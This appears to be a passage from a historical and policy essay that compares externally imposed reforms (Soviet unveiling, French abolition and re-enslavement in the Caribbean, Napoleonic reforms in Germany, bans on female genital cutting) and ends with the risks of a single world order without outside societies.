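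Historians disagree about how much local support the Soviet campaign against the veil had. *Veiled Empire* (2005), Cincotta's review of Douglas Northrop's book of the same name, summarises Northrop's view that the Soviet Union was a colonial empire that acted against the wishes of most Uzbeks. In Northrop's account, the veil became a battleground between Uzbek national identity and Soviet plans. Marianne Kamp thinks this leaves out Uzbeks who wanted change. Muslim reformers had argued for girls' education before the revolution, and some Uzbek women joined the campaign willingly. She also notes that Uzbek men rarely attacked Russians, which is odd if they were mainly resisting foreign rule.

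Northrop could answer that an unarmed neighbour was much safer to attack than a Russian official. The two historians also used different evidence. Northrop relied heavily on party files, in which officials reported trouble, while Kamp interviewed elderly women, many of whom had gained an education and a career from the Soviet system. Local support probably came from a committed minority, which in 1927 was too small to protect the women who unveiled.

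The Soviet government stayed for another 64 years. It punished attackers, sometimes with death, and brought women into schools, factories and cotton farms. Keller reports that fewer than 1% of Turkmen girls attended school in 1926–27, but that 9% of rural Turkmen girls did by 1930. The *paranji* remained common in many places through the 1930s and became rare only after the Second World War. By 1991 most women in Uzbekistan had never worn one, and nearly all could read.

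The *paranji* did not return on any scale after the Soviet Union broke up, although headscarves became more common. This does not clearly show what happens without an enforcer, because Islam Karimov, who had run Uzbekistan's Communist Party, stayed on as president until 2016 and restricted religious dress. Local officials trained under Moscow kept much of its policy. Soviet rule was less successful at ending customs that families could hide. Bride abduction continues in neighbouring Kyrgyzstan despite laws against it.

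### Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue

Two of France's Caribbean colonies make a better comparison, because France freed the slaves in both and then tried to re-enslave them. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, slaves had been in revolt since 1791. French officials there declared them free in 1793, partly to win their help against Spanish and British invaders. The National Convention in Paris extended abolition to all French colonies on 4 February 1794.

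British troops held Guadeloupe, which had about 90,000 slaves, when Victor Hugues landed with a French fleet in June 1794. He brought roughly 1,100 soldiers and a copy of France's 1794 decree abolishing slavery. He recruited former slaves and drove the British out by the end of the year, but he forced most of the freed people to keep working on the plantations. The decree never took effect in nearby Martinique because Britain held that island.

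Napoleon Bonaparte took power in 1799 and wanted to revive the sugar colonies. The armies he sent to the two colonies landed in the first half of 1802. In Guadeloupe, General Antoine Richepance began by disarming Black soldiers as they reported for duty. One senior officer of colour, Magloire Pélage, cooperated with him, while another, Louis Delgrès, led a revolt. On 28 May, with French troops closing in, Delgrès and several hundred followers blew themselves up on a plantation at Matouba. Thousands of people died in the fighting and the reprisals. Slavery returned and lasted until 1848.

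In Saint-Domingue, Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who governed the colony, had a veteran army of some 20,000 men. He too had required freed people to work on plantations, but his constitution of 1801 abolished slavery forever. The French general Charles Leclerc won over several of Louverture's commanders in the spring of 1802 and deported Louverture to France. News then arrived that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. Revolt spread across the countryside, and in October the commanders Jean-Jacques Dessalines and Henri Christophe changed sides again. Yellow fever killed much of the French army, including Leclerc. Britain went back to war with France in 1803 and cut off the army's supplies. The last French forces in the west surrendered that November, and Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

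Each colony had eight or nine years of legal freedom before France tried to reverse it, so the length of enforcement cannot explain the different results. Guadeloupe's freed people did not want slavery back either. The clearest difference is that Saint-Domingue's army was much larger, had governed the colony for years, and had officers who could regroup after Louverture's arrest. It also helped that Saint-Domingue had about five times as many people, far more land to retreat into, and Guadeloupe's example as a warning. Even so, Leclerc's successors might have won had it not been for yellow fever and the British navy.

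Mill could cite Saint-Domingue as support, since its people had fought for their freedom before France recognised it. But former slaves in Guadeloupe had also fought bravely, against the British in 1794 and against Richepance in 1802, and they were too few to secure their freedom.

### Conditions for survival

Long enforcement seems to help mainly by giving a new generation time to grow up with the reform, and that time is useful if people spend it acquiring land, schooling, jobs or habits that they want to keep. A slow generational change fits the case of Uzbekistan, where the veil lasted for decades after the first campaign. But freedom in Saint-Domingue survived after less than ten years, while Chinese men wore the Manchu braid for more than 260 years and largely gave it up within about 20 years of the dynasty's fall. Some had grown fond of the braid and resisted cutting it off, but few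 had anything important to lose.

Whether a reform lasts also depends on how many people gain from it and, just as much, on how strong the people who want the old practice back are. Japanese tenants who became landowners could vote to protect their farms. Afghan girls have as large a stake in reform as anyone, but that has not reopened their schools. The widows protected by the ban on sati had almost no power when British rule ended in 1947, yet the ban survived because India's new leaders supported it and no powerful group stood to profit from its repeal.

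The third condition is a means of defence. Where courts and elections work, supporters can defend a reform by voting, suing or lobbying. Campaigners in the Gambia used lobbying in 2024 to save a law against female genital cutting. Elsewhere, the reform may need an army, but armed forces can still lose, as they did in the Afghan republic, which had several hundred thousand soldiers and police on paper, and in Guadeloupe, which had trained Black troops. Weapons protected the reform in Saint-Domingue because the people facing re-enslavement controlled enough of them and had commanders who could keep fighting without French support.

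## Long-run effects of French rule in Germany and Italy

Napoleon restored slavery in Guadeloupe, but in Europe his governments abolished serfdom and attacked the privileges of the nobility. Between 1792 and 1815, French armies occupied large parts of Germany and nearly all of mainland Italy. France ruled some German territories for 19 years, some for three or six, and others not at all. Economists have used these differences to study whether imposed laws last after the occupying army leaves, and whether those laws make people better off.

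### What the French imposed

In eighteenth-century Germany a person's rights depended on birth and occupation. Peasants owed dues or labour to a lord, who often judged their disputes too. Guilds, the associations of master craftsmen, decided who could practise a trade. Many cities restricted where Jews could live and work, and some barred them entirely.

The French abolished what was left of serfdom, let peasants buy out their lords' claims on their land, and opened the trades to people outside the guilds. The civil code of 1804 put nobles and commoners under the same private law. Jews became citizens in the lands France annexed, as they had in France in 1791. Napoleon's brother Jérôme, king of the new German state of Westphalia, gave Jews there full equality in 1808.

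*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, 2011) argues that the French wanted to break the power of the aristocracy and the clergy, partly to make occupied territory easier to control. Economic growth was not the aim. Napoleon was also willing to compromise. *The French revolution and German industrialization* (Kopsidis and Bromley, 2016) points out that by 1810 he was telling his German allies that the code did not suit their country, and that nobles kept many feudal dues by redefining them as ordinary rent.

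### Which laws survived 1815

The fate of the guilds shows how much depended on who took over when the French left. These are Acemoglu and Cantoni's dates, some of which their critics dispute:

| Territory | Years of French rule | Ruler after 1815 | Guilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | 19 | Prussia | Abolished 1795 |
| Province of Westphalia | 6 | Prussia | Abolished 1809 |
| Brunswick | 6 | Old dynasty | Abolished 1808, restored 1815, abolished again 1864 |
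| Hesse-Kassel | 6 | Old dynasty | Abolished 1808, restored 1816, abolished again 1869 |
| Hanover | 3 | Old dynasty | Abolished 1808, restored 1815, abolished again 1869 |

Six years of French rule ended the guilds for good in the province of Westphalia but not in Brunswick, so the length of the occupation can't be the whole explanation. Prussia, which governed Westphalia after the French, had started similar reforms of its own and had little reason to undo the French ones. The returning princes, by contrast, based their claim to rule on the old order, and the elector of Hesse-Kassel even made his soldiers wear pigtails again.

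Prussian officials in the Rhineland wanted Prussian law to replace the civil code that France had imposed. Local lawyers and businessmen had prospered under the code and fought to keep it. It stayed in force until a common German code replaced it in 1900, more than 80 years after French rule ended.

### Measuring the effect on growth

Nobody has reliable income figures for these territories around 1800, so Acemoglu and Cantoni used urbanisation, the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. Their data cover 19 territories at six dates from 1700 to 1900.

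The basic comparison is between changes over time in occupied and unoccupied territories. Suppose, as an invented example, that between 1800 and 1900 the urban share rises from 10% to 40% in an occupied territory and from 8% to 33% in an unoccupied one. The gap in 1900 is seven percentage points, but two of those already existed in 1800. The occupied territory gained 30 points and the other 25, so the estimated effect of French rule is five points. This estimate is correct only if both urban shares would have risen by the same amount without French rule.

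The real averages for Germany west of the river Elbe, where conditions were most alike, look like this:

| Year | Occupied territories | Unoccupied territories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 8.0 |

The occupied territories pulled ahead by 7.5 points measured from 1750, but by less than five measured from 1800. By 1800 the French had held the Rhineland for only about five years and the other territories not at all, so they can have had little to do with the widening of the gap before then.

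Acemoglu and Cantoni's main estimate, based on the number of years of French rule, implies that 19 years of French rule raised the urban share by about 12 percentage points by 1900. There was no effect in 1850. They think this timing makes sense because open trades and equal laws mattered most once factories and railways arrived in the second half of the century.

The estimate is not very precise. Neither the 1875 nor the 1900 figure is statistically significant on its own. The estimates for the years after 1800 are jointly borderline significant when larger territories get more weight, but far from significant when all territories are weighted equally.

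To find out whether the laws were responsible, Acemoglu and Cantoni also built a reform index. It is the average number of years that four reforms had been in force in each territory: a civil code with equality before the law, the end of serfdom, land reform and the end of the guilds. By 1850 Brunswick had had six years of the code, 26 without serfdom, 25 of land reform and seven without guilds, an average of 16. The Rhineland scored about 50.

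A state that chose to reform may have been growing already, so they used only the part of the reform index that French rule predicts, much as Logan used the free Black population of 1860 to predict Black officeholding. For instance, if ten years of French rule went with ten extra years of reform and three extra points of urbanisation, each year of reform would add 0.3 points. Their actual estimate is 0.29. In 1900 the occupied territories were about 18 years of reform ahead of the unoccupied ones west of the Elbe, which would account for roughly five points of urbanisation.

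This method assumes that the French did not happen to occupy places with better prospects, and that the occupation affected growth only through the reforms. Acemoglu and Cantoni consider it clear that the reforms did no harm, but accept that the benefits are significant only in some versions of the analysis.

### Wrong dates, coal and an earlier start

Kopsidis and Bromley think the whole exercise fails. They changed 31 of the 57 dates they checked, and dropped serfdom from the index because it had practically disappeared from western Germany before the French arrived. Their biggest change concerns equality before the law. The original index dates this to 1900 in most unoccupied states, when the common German code took effect. Kopsidis and Bromley count earlier laws that they believe did the same job, such as Prussia's edict of October 1807. This changes the average index for 1850 a great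 deal:

| Territories | Original index | Kopsidis and Bromley's index |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Unoccupied, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Unoccupied, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

On the corrected dates, the occupied territories had hardly any head start in reform, so reform could not explain much of their growth.

What counts as equality before the law is a matter of judgement. Prussia declared its peasants free in 1807, but landlords could still act as judges on their estates until 1849. So 1807 looks too early for Prussia, and the original date of 1900 is surely too late.

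Kopsidis and Bromley also stress that most of the occupations were brief, and calculate that only 5% of Germans lived under French rule for more than six years. Their own population figures give about 14%, so they seem to have multiplied by the occupied territories' share of the population twice.

Kopsidis and Bromley's alternative explanation is coal. Railways and steelmaking created huge demand for it from the 1840s, and new techniques had just made the deep seams of the Ruhr accessible. Of the three territories that became major producers, the Rhineland and neighbouring Mark had been under French rule, while Silesia had not. In their data, each extra million tonnes of coal is associated with about 0.7 points more urbanisation.

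When Acemoglu and Cantoni left out Mark, which contained the Ruhr coalfield, their estimate barely changed. Excluding Mark does not address the Rhineland, where industry was already well developed before the French Revolution. Coal output is also an imperfect measure, because growing towns and factories increase coal mining.

The Prussian reforms are hard to classify as external or internal. Officials had debated ending serfdom for decades but acted only after Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806. France did not order the reforms, so this report counts them as internal, but they would probably have come later without the defeat. Treating Prussia as a case without French influence therefore understates that influence.

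### Patents and religion

Donges, Meier and Silva (2021), in *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation*, tested the same idea with data on 881 German counties. They counted patents whose owners had paid to renew them for at least ten years, a sign that the inventions were valuable. Around 1900, counties with the longest French occupation had more than twice as many of these patents per person as unoccupied counties. The civil code and the end of the guilds seem to have mattered more than the reforms in the countryside.

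They also answer Kopsidis and Bromley. The patent result holds with the revised dates, although they consider the original dates more accurate. It also holds, at a somewhat lower level, after they control for coal mining and the share of people working in industry.

Donges and his co-authors support their case with the peace negotiations of 1814–15, in which Prussia sought the kingdom of Saxony. The French had never ruled Saxony, and contemporaries thought it had excellent economic prospects. Britain and Austria refused, and Prussia had to accept the Rhineland and Westphalia instead, which later produced more patents per person than Saxony. The episode suggests that the French had not simply occupied the most promising regions. But Prussia also had military reasons to prefer Saxony, which bordered its heartland, while the Rhineland was far away and exposed to a French attack.

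Germany had no national patent register before 1877, so the patent study can't show whether the occupied counties were already more inventive before the French came.

Lecce and Ogliari (2019), in *Institutional Transplant and Cultural Proximity*, found that French reforms worked better in Prussian counties with more Catholics, which were religiously closer to France. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, reanalysed the evidence and thinks this result reflects geography rather than culture. The Catholic counties under French rule were mostly in the west, which was more developed long before Napoleon. After accounting for how far west each county lies, Edwards found no benefit from French rule and no effect of religion.

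Edwards also gives a good reason to distrust urbanisation as a measure. Around 1800, about a quarter of the population lived in towns in both western and eastern Prussia. But manufacturing employed 9.7% of the population in the west and only 3.6% in the east, because so much western industry was in villages. Urbanisation figures would miss most of the west's industrial head start.

His own method is limited because 204 of the 238 Prussian counties that came under French control were in the west, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of French rule from the effect of being western. When Acemoglu and Cantoni made a similar correction for longitude across Germany, their estimate went up. The evidence rules out the idea that imposed reforms ruined these economies, but it does not establish that the reforms made them rich.

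### Italy

*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the German study, also compared countries across Europe and found a similar pattern. Results within Italy are more mixed.

After more than a decade of direct French rule in Piedmont, in north-west Italy, its king returned in 1814 and brought back the laws of the previous century. In 1837, his successors adopted a civil code close to the French one. In Naples, where the French had abolished feudalism in 1806, the returning Bourbon king kept the abolition and issued a code based largely on Napoleon's.

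Keeping the law that abolished feudalism did not make southern Italy prosperous. The barons lost their courts, but much of the common land meant for villagers went to people who were already well off. In *Naples and Napoleon* (2006), John Davis describes the long quarrels that followed.

Sicily can be compared with the mainland south because the British navy kept the French out of it. The economic historian Emanuele Felice estimates that regional income in 1871 was higher in Sicily than in Calabria and Basilicata, even though the French had ruled both mainland regions for nine years. But Sicily also had an outside reformer, the British commander Lord William Bentinck, who later banned sati in Bengal. Sicily's parliament abolished feudalism in 1812 under pressure from him.

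### The reversal of Jewish emancipation

Growth figures do not measure whether people gave up a practice willingly. A town could industrialise while its citizens still wanted to exclude their Jewish neighbours, and several German cities did exclude them after 1815.

Frankfurt's Jews obtained equal citizenship in 1811 from the grand duke whom Napoleon had installed, in return for 440,000 florins. When the city regained its independence, it cancelled their equality and kept the money. A compromise in 1824 gave them most private rights but no political ones, and for another ten years the city allowed only 15 Jewish marriages a year. Lübeck and Bremen went further and expelled the Jewish families who had settled there under French rule.

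The peace settlement gave the cities a legal excuse. A draft of the German Confederation's founding treaty would have protected the rights that Jews already had *in* the German states. The final text of 1815 protected only rights granted *by* those states. The cities argued that the French had granted their Jewish residents' rights, so the treaty did not protect them.

French rule was not consistently good for Jews. In March 1808 Napoleon restricted Jewish moneylending and made Jewish traders apply for a licence every year. Prussia kept the French civil code in the Rhineland, and it also kept this decree there until 1847. Prussia also barred Jews there from practising law, and Karl Marx's father, a lawyer in Trier, became a Protestant to keep his profession.

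The French civil code had lawyers and merchants to defend it, whereas Jews were a small minority whose competitors sat on the city councils. Jews regained legal equality only as German politicians came to support it. Frankfurt restored it in 1864, and an 1869 law extended it across northern Germany, then to the whole German Empire by 1871. No foreign army imposed that law, but the Nazis still took citizenship away from German Jews in 1935.

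## Coercion and backlash: female genital cutting

German cities cancelled Jewish equality after 1815 on the grounds that the French had granted it. Defenders of female genital cutting have similarly objected to bans as foreign for almost a century. Three colonial-era campaigns against the practice, two in Kenya and one in Sudan, provoked so much defiance that they have become standard examples of backlash, in which an attempt to suppress a practice increases support for it.

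Female genital cutting means removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It ranges from a small nick to infibulation, in which the cutter removes tissue and closes the wound almost completely. It has no known health benefits and can cause infections, lifelong pain, infertility and dangerous complications in childbirth.

UNICEF's *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (2026) reports that more than 230 million girls and women have undergone female genital cutting, and that another 4.5 million girls are at risk in 2026. allAfrica's *West Africa* puts 144 million of the total in Africa. Global Issues' *Over 230 million women and girls subjected to female genital mutilation* (2024) reports that UNICEF first published the 230 million figure in 2024, and that it was 30 million higher than the 2016 estimate. But the risk to each girl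 has been falling. In the countries where cutting is common, it now affects about one girl in three, compared with one in two in 1990, according to a UN statement on allAfrica. The total can still rise because these countries' populations are growing fast.

### Why no family can stop alone

Many people who dislike cutting live in places where nearly everyone does it. *The Saleema initiative in Sudan to abandon female genital mutilation* cites surveys in which 87% of Sudanese women had undergone cutting, but 52% thought the practice should stop. The first figure reflects what these women's parents decided years ago, which helps explain the gap. But some mothers do cut their daughters despite not wanting to.

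The political scientist Gerry Mackie offered the best-known explanation. If men will marry only women who have been cut, a family that stops by itself may leave its daughter without a husband. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), he called cutting a convention that each family follows because the others do. He says of the parents, "They do it because they love their daughters" (UC San Diego, *It takes a village or 10*).

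*Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) sets out a simple version of the coordination theory before testing it. Suppose that 100 families marry among themselves. A successful marriage is worth 10 points to a family, and cutting a daughter subtracts 2 because of the pain and danger. Families meet at random, and a match succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. If 70 families cut, a family that cuts can expect 5 points (70% of 10, minus 2), while one that does not can expect 3 (30% of 10).

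| Families that cut | Expected points if you cut | Expected points if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 0 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 0% | −2 | 10 |

The tipping point in this example is 60%. In general it is (b + c)/(2b), where b is the number of points a marriage is worth and c is the number a family loses by cutting. Above the tipping point, families do better by cutting, so the practice spreads to everyone. Below it, they do better by stopping, and the practice dies out. All 100 families would prefer a village without cutting, where each gets 10 points instead of 8, but the first one to stop gets nothing.

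A campaign that persuades 41 of the 100 families to stop at the same time, and lets the rest know, should therefore end the practice. A smaller group can also succeed if its members promise to marry their sons to one another's daughters, as the Chinese footbinding pledges required. Mackie recommended such pledges for Africa, together with education and the pressure of international opinion.

### Colonial bans in Kenya and Sudan

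In 1929, the Church of Scotland Mission and several other Protestant missions in central Kenya told their Kikuyu church members and teachers to renounce female genital cutting or leave. The missions had no police to enforce this, but they ran nearly all the schools. Some missions also demanded that their members leave the Kikuyu Central Association, a political group campaigning over land that white settlers had taken.

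Most church members at some stations walked out. Young people sang songs that mocked the missionaries and colonial officials, until the government banned the songs. Parents started their own schools, which accepted children whether or not their families practised cutting. These schools grew into two large networks, but the government closed most of the schools in 1952, at the start of the Mau Mau uprising. Jomo Kenyatta, the association's general secretary and later Kenya's first president, defended cutting in a 1938 book as essential to Kikuyu life.

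In Meru, further north-east, a council of local male elders, supported by British officials, banned cutting throughout the district in April 1956. The historian Lynn Thomas found that girls responded by buying razor blades and cutting one another, because the older women who normally did it feared punishment. People called these girls *Ngaitana*, which means "I will circumcise myself". Over the next three years, the courts charged more than 2,400 people with breaking the ban.

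Thomas interviewed women who had taken part, and not all of their reasons were political. Cutting made a girl an adult who could marry, and neighbours might still regard those who missed it as children. The authorities had also been inconsistent. In earlier decades, officials in Meru had encouraged families to cut girls at a younger age, to prevent abortions among girls who became pregnant before the ceremony.

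Sudan, which Britain governed jointly with Egypt, made infibulation a crime in 1946 but still allowed a milder form of cutting. Many parents hurried to infibulate their daughters before the law took effect. When the authorities in the town of Rufa'a jailed a woman under the new law, a crowd led by Mahmoud Mohammed Taha, a nationalist and religious reformer, broke into the prison and freed her. Taha spent two years in prison for it. He wanted education to end infibulation and objected to a colonial government jailing Sudanese women. The government rarely enforced the law after that.

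### Did the bans increase cutting?

Nobody counted how many girls were cut before and after these bans. But cutting was already close to universal in all three places, so the bans could hardly have made it much more common. In northern Sudan's first national survey on the subject, in the late 1970s, about 96% of women had been cut. Most of the girls in Meru who cut themselves would have gone through the ceremony within a few years anyway. The bans mainly affected when girls were cut and who did the cutting. These changes still did harm, since some of the Sudanese girls were very young and the girls in Meru had no experienced cutter.

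Colonial bans let defenders of cutting present it as resistance to foreign rule, and made life difficult for local people who wanted to end it. Outside criticism provoked a similar backlash long after independence. By one account, Western feminists at a 1980 UN women's conference in Copenhagen attacked cutting so contemptuously that African delegates who had been working against it felt obliged to defend it.

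Cutting eventually lost its symbolic importance for many Kikuyu. In Kenya's 2014 national survey, about 15% of Kikuyu women aged 15 to 49 had undergone it, compared with about 94% of Kenyan Somali women, whose communities had never fought the missions over the practice. Kikuyu families' greater access to cities and schools, including the schools they had founded in protest, probably explains much of the difference. The crisis of 1929 may have delayed the decline by a generation, but it did not prevent it.

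### Tostan's classes and declarations

A very different kind of campaign began in Senegal. Tostan, a charity founded in 1991 by Molly Melching, an American living there, runs village classes in the local language. The current programme lasts about three years, starting with human rights, health and problem solving, then moving on to reading, arithmetic and managing small projects. The teachers do not tell participants to give up cutting. Participants teach what they have learned to a friend or relative.

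In 1997 women who had taken the classes in Malicounda Bambara, a village near the coast, announced that they would stop the practice. People in nearby villages were angry, partly because nobody had consulted them. An imam, Demba Diawara, pointed out that his own village could not stop unless the villages its children married into stopped too, and he walked from one to the next to talk to his relatives. Thirteen villages made a joint declaration in 1998. Mackie learned that summer that Senegalese villagers had reinvented the pledge without having heard of his theory. Thousands of communities have since made declarations, usually at a large public festival.

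Nafissatou Diop and colleagues published the best-known evaluation in 2004. They compared 20 villages in the Kolda region where Tostan was teaching with 20 similar villages where it was not, and interviewed people before and after the classes. Among women who attended, the reported share of daughters aged ten or under who had been cut fell from about 54% to 40%. There was no comparable fall in the other villages.

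This is encouraging but not conclusive. Diop's team did not assign villages to the programme at random, so the Tostan villages may already have been more open to change. The team also relied on what mothers said, and Senegal had made cutting a crime in 1999. A mother who had spent months discussing the dangers of cutting, and who could go to prison for admitting to it, had reason to deny it. In a later interview study, Diop and others found that most people in villages that had made declarations said they had stopped, although some families were continuing in secret.

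National surveys show a much slower decline than the theory predicts. In Senegal, 28% of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone cutting in 2005 and about 25% in 2019. Figures for adult women lag behind changes in the practice, because most cutting is done in early childhood. But the share of girls under 15 who had been cut also stayed at around 13% to 16% during the 2010s. This suggests that the declarations did not set off a rapid collapse of the practice across the country. Tostan's classes may still have worked where they were held, since Tostan reached only some of the communities that practise cutting.

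People often describe Tostan as community-led, and the villagers do decide whether to make a declaration. But the charity has an American founder, and most of its money comes from UNICEF, Western governments and foreign foundations. Its work is good evidence that outsiders can help without coercion, but not that villages would have changed at the same time without outside help.

### Neighbours who disagree

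If Mackie's theory is correct, the share of girls cut in a village should be near either 100% or zero, since any mixture is unstable. Efferson and his colleagues tested this in 45 communities in Gezira, a farming state in Sudan. Parents might have answered direct questions falsely, because they knew what officials wanted to hear. But families there put henna on a girl's feet when they cut her, and at no other time in her childhood. The researchers photographed the feet of nearly all girls starting primary school, about 2,300, soon after the summer holidays, when most cutting took place. Doctors also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for being cut.

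One community had a cutting rate of 100%, and the other 44 were spread fairly evenly between the extremes, with no gap separating villages that cut from villages that did not. Families who cut often lived next door to families who did not. The team also gave 2,260 adults a test that measures how quickly they connect pictures of cut and uncut girls with good or bad words. The scores formed a single hump near the middle, whereas if two rival norms existed, most people should have leaned clearly one way or the other.

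If these communities were moving from one norm to the other, as a defender of the theory could reply, the change must be slow enough for nearly all of them to be in the middle at once. Social pressure then cannot be speeding up the change very much, although that was the theory's main promise to campaigners. Each village might instead contain two separate groups who marry only among themselves, but Efferson and colleagues built a larger model that allowed for this, and it still predicted that villages would end up near zero or 100%.

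The researchers explain this by saying that families differ in how much they value cutting for its own sake. Suppose a family in the invented village believes God requires cutting, and values this at 15 points. Even if all its neighbours stop, it gets 13 points by cutting and 10 by not cutting, so it carries on. A public declaration would not change its mind. Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers, says in a University of Zurich statement that declarations may simply bring together families already inclined to stop.

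In every community in the study, some families said they would refuse a marriage over cutting. Efferson told Dewedar, a science reporter, that his team had not tested any programmes. The tipping model looks too simple, but surveys from 11 African countries suggest that parents' decisions often depend on what people around them do.

*Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* (Myers, Gurmu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding from a survey of 5,163 adults in a district where a woman once had to be cut before she could marry. Only 6.3% said they wanted it for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and almost nobody thought their neighbours would approve. But supporters tended to chat with, respect or borrow money from other supporters. Some respondents were probably hiding their views, since the practice is illegal and an indirect method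 had put support at 22% only five years earlier.

Vogt and her colleagues drew on the disagreement within villages to design a campaign that would not seem foreign. They made four versions of a film about a Sudanese family. One didn't mention cutting. In the other three, the relatives argued about it and finally decided to stop. They argued about health and religion in one version, marriage prospects in another, and both in the third. The Conversation's *In Sudan, movies made by researchers* reports that about 8,000 adults in 127 communities watched a randomly chosen version.

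In *Changing cultural attitudes towards female genital cutting* (2016), Vogt, Zaid and colleagues reported that all three films about cutting improved attitudes to uncut girls, and that the one with both kinds of argument had the most lasting effect. However, they measured attitudes only once, at most about a week after the screening, and did not check whether anyone stopped cutting. The experiment shows that outsiders can strengthen one side of a local argument without provoking much opposition, which is what the alliance view recommends.

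### What national laws do

Fifty-nine countries now have laws against cutting. Most African governments passed theirs after independence, sometimes under pressure. In 1996 the US Congress told American representatives at the World Bank and similar lenders to oppose many loans to countries that practised cutting and had no education programme against it. Several West African countries banned cutting within three years. Local women's groups had also been asking for such laws, so it is hard to know how much the threat mattered.

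A ban gives parents a reason to hide the cutting. Some cut their daughters as babies, without a ceremony, because a baby cannot tell a teacher. Others take their daughters across a border. Bans also make surveys less reliable. In northern Ghana, researchers interviewed the same women in 1995 and 2000, before and after a campaign that publicised the country's new law. Of the women who said in 1995 that they had been cut, 13% denied it in 2000, including about half of the youngest.

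Laws can still help where opinion is already divided. The anthropologist Bettina Shell-Duncan and her colleagues found that Senegal's law led communities that strongly supported cutting to do it in secret. But where people were already arguing about the practice, the law gave those who wanted to stop an excuse to do so.

Burkina Faso is the best case for enforcement. It banned cutting in 1996, after several years of public campaigns led by its own government. It set up a telephone line for reporting planned cuttings, sent out police patrols and convicted hundreds of people. The share of women aged 15 to 49 who had undergone cutting fell from 76% in 2010 to 56% in 2021, when it was about 32% among those aged 15 to 19. Ben Crisman and colleagues compared girls at risk just before and after the ban, and estimated that it spared almost 240,000 girls in ten years.

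Kudo, an economist, gives more credit to changing attitudes. He compared Burkina Faso with its neighbour Mali, which had no such law. Women born before the campaigns had undergone cutting at very similar rates in the two countries, yet today people of every age in Burkina Faso dislike it much more than Malians do. Older people there must have changed their minds later in life, or learned to say they disliked it. Either way, the police were supporting a campaign that had tried to persuade people for years, and Burkina Faso had no colonial power for opponents to blame.

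Some campaigners wonder whether a milder form of cutting could be a step towards ending the practice. *A stepping stone approach to norm transitions* points out that a milder version could make a harmful custom easier to abandon, but could also become permanent itself. Sudan tried something like this with a 1946 law, with poor results, although the law's colonial origin makes it a bad test. UN agencies oppose the idea, and UN Women and its partners have called it dangerous to argue that doctors should do the cutting.

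### The Gambia

The Gambia banned cutting in 2015, but hardly anything happened for the next eight years. President Yahya Jammeh, an autocrat, announced the ban after years of campaigning by Gambian women, and parliament made it law a month later. When he lost power in 2017, some families believed the ban had ended too. In a 2019–20 survey, about 73% of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone cutting, most before the age of five. In taz's *Genitalverstümmelung in Gambia*, a Gambian mother says people prefer to cut infants because they will not remember the pain and are easier to hold down.

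The backlash in The Gambia began in August 2023, when the courts finally enforced the ban and convicted three women of cutting eight infant girls. The Standard's *The Gambia at risk of rolling back anti-FGM laws* (2026) reports that religious leaders paid the women's fines and campaigned against the ban as foreign and un-Islamic. The Supreme Islamic Council then ruled that Islam requires cutting, which many Muslim scholars elsewhere deny. In March 2024 members of parliament voted 42 to 4 to advance a bill to repeal the ban, but they rejected it that July after months of lobbying by survivors and doctors.

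The MP who proposed the repeal then joined religious leaders in asking the Supreme Court to strike down the ban. They argue that it violates their constitutional rights to religion and culture. In August 2025, a one-month-old girl bled to death after being cut. A prominent Muslim leader testified for the plaintiffs. When a lawyer asked him about the deaths of two babies, he answered that "if someone dies, it's God's will".

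The government opened its defence in July 2026. Its first witness testified that parliament had followed all the required steps in 2015, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). The Point's *Supreme Court rejects plaintiffs' bid to expunge National Assembly records* (2026) reports that the judges refused to exclude the parliamentary records. The court then heard medical experts but had not ruled by early August. If it strikes down the law, the Gambia will probably be the first country to remove a ban on cutting.

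Opponents of the Gambian ban call it foreign. No foreign power imposed it, but much of the money for campaigning against cutting comes from abroad, which makes their case easier to argue. That money is also becoming less certain. UN agencies warned in February 2026 that local programmes may have to shrink without steady funding.

Keeping the ban would not be enough to end cutting in the Gambia. The Standard's *Women's Activism In The Context Of Religious Counter-mobilisation* explains that traditional chiefs run the courts that most rural people use, so a law they ignore has little force in the villages. The Associated Press's *Meet Gambia's fathers fighting against female genital cutting* describes more than 30 clubs of fathers who are trying to persuade other men to stop. A Gambian charity started the clubs after women said they wanted to give up cutting but could not decide for their families.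 In the Upper River Region, where 97% of women have been cut, the clubs fund themselves.

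## Could an order with no outside power correct itself?

Campaigners in the Gambia can raise money in Europe, much as Malabari took his case against child marriage to London. Under a single order, a world authority with no rival, reformers would have nobody abroad to turn to. The worry about such an order runs like this:

1. Many societies gave up entrenched practices only under pressure from outside.
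2. A single order has no outside.
3. Advanced AI could also close the routes by which insiders have changed their societies.
4. People who survive into a bad future may therefore be unable to correct it, so the option value argument is weakest where we most need it.

### What a single order would lose

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls major matters such as taxation and territory. Both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would qualify. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth.

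The inhabitants of a bad singleton would lack the outside help available to people in one state among many. Bostrom points out that when such a state goes wrong, its rivals may overtake or invade it. Its people may emigrate, foreign inventions eventually reach it, and reformers can point to countries that are doing better.

Only one of these remedies is coercion; the others work through competition, exit and example, and have helped to end practices without force. Kang Youwei argued that footbinding made foreigners laugh at China, and Brazilian politicians knew it looked bad to be the last country in the Americas with slavery. So even someone who thinks foreign navies and sanctions achieved very little has a reason to worry about a world with no outside societies.

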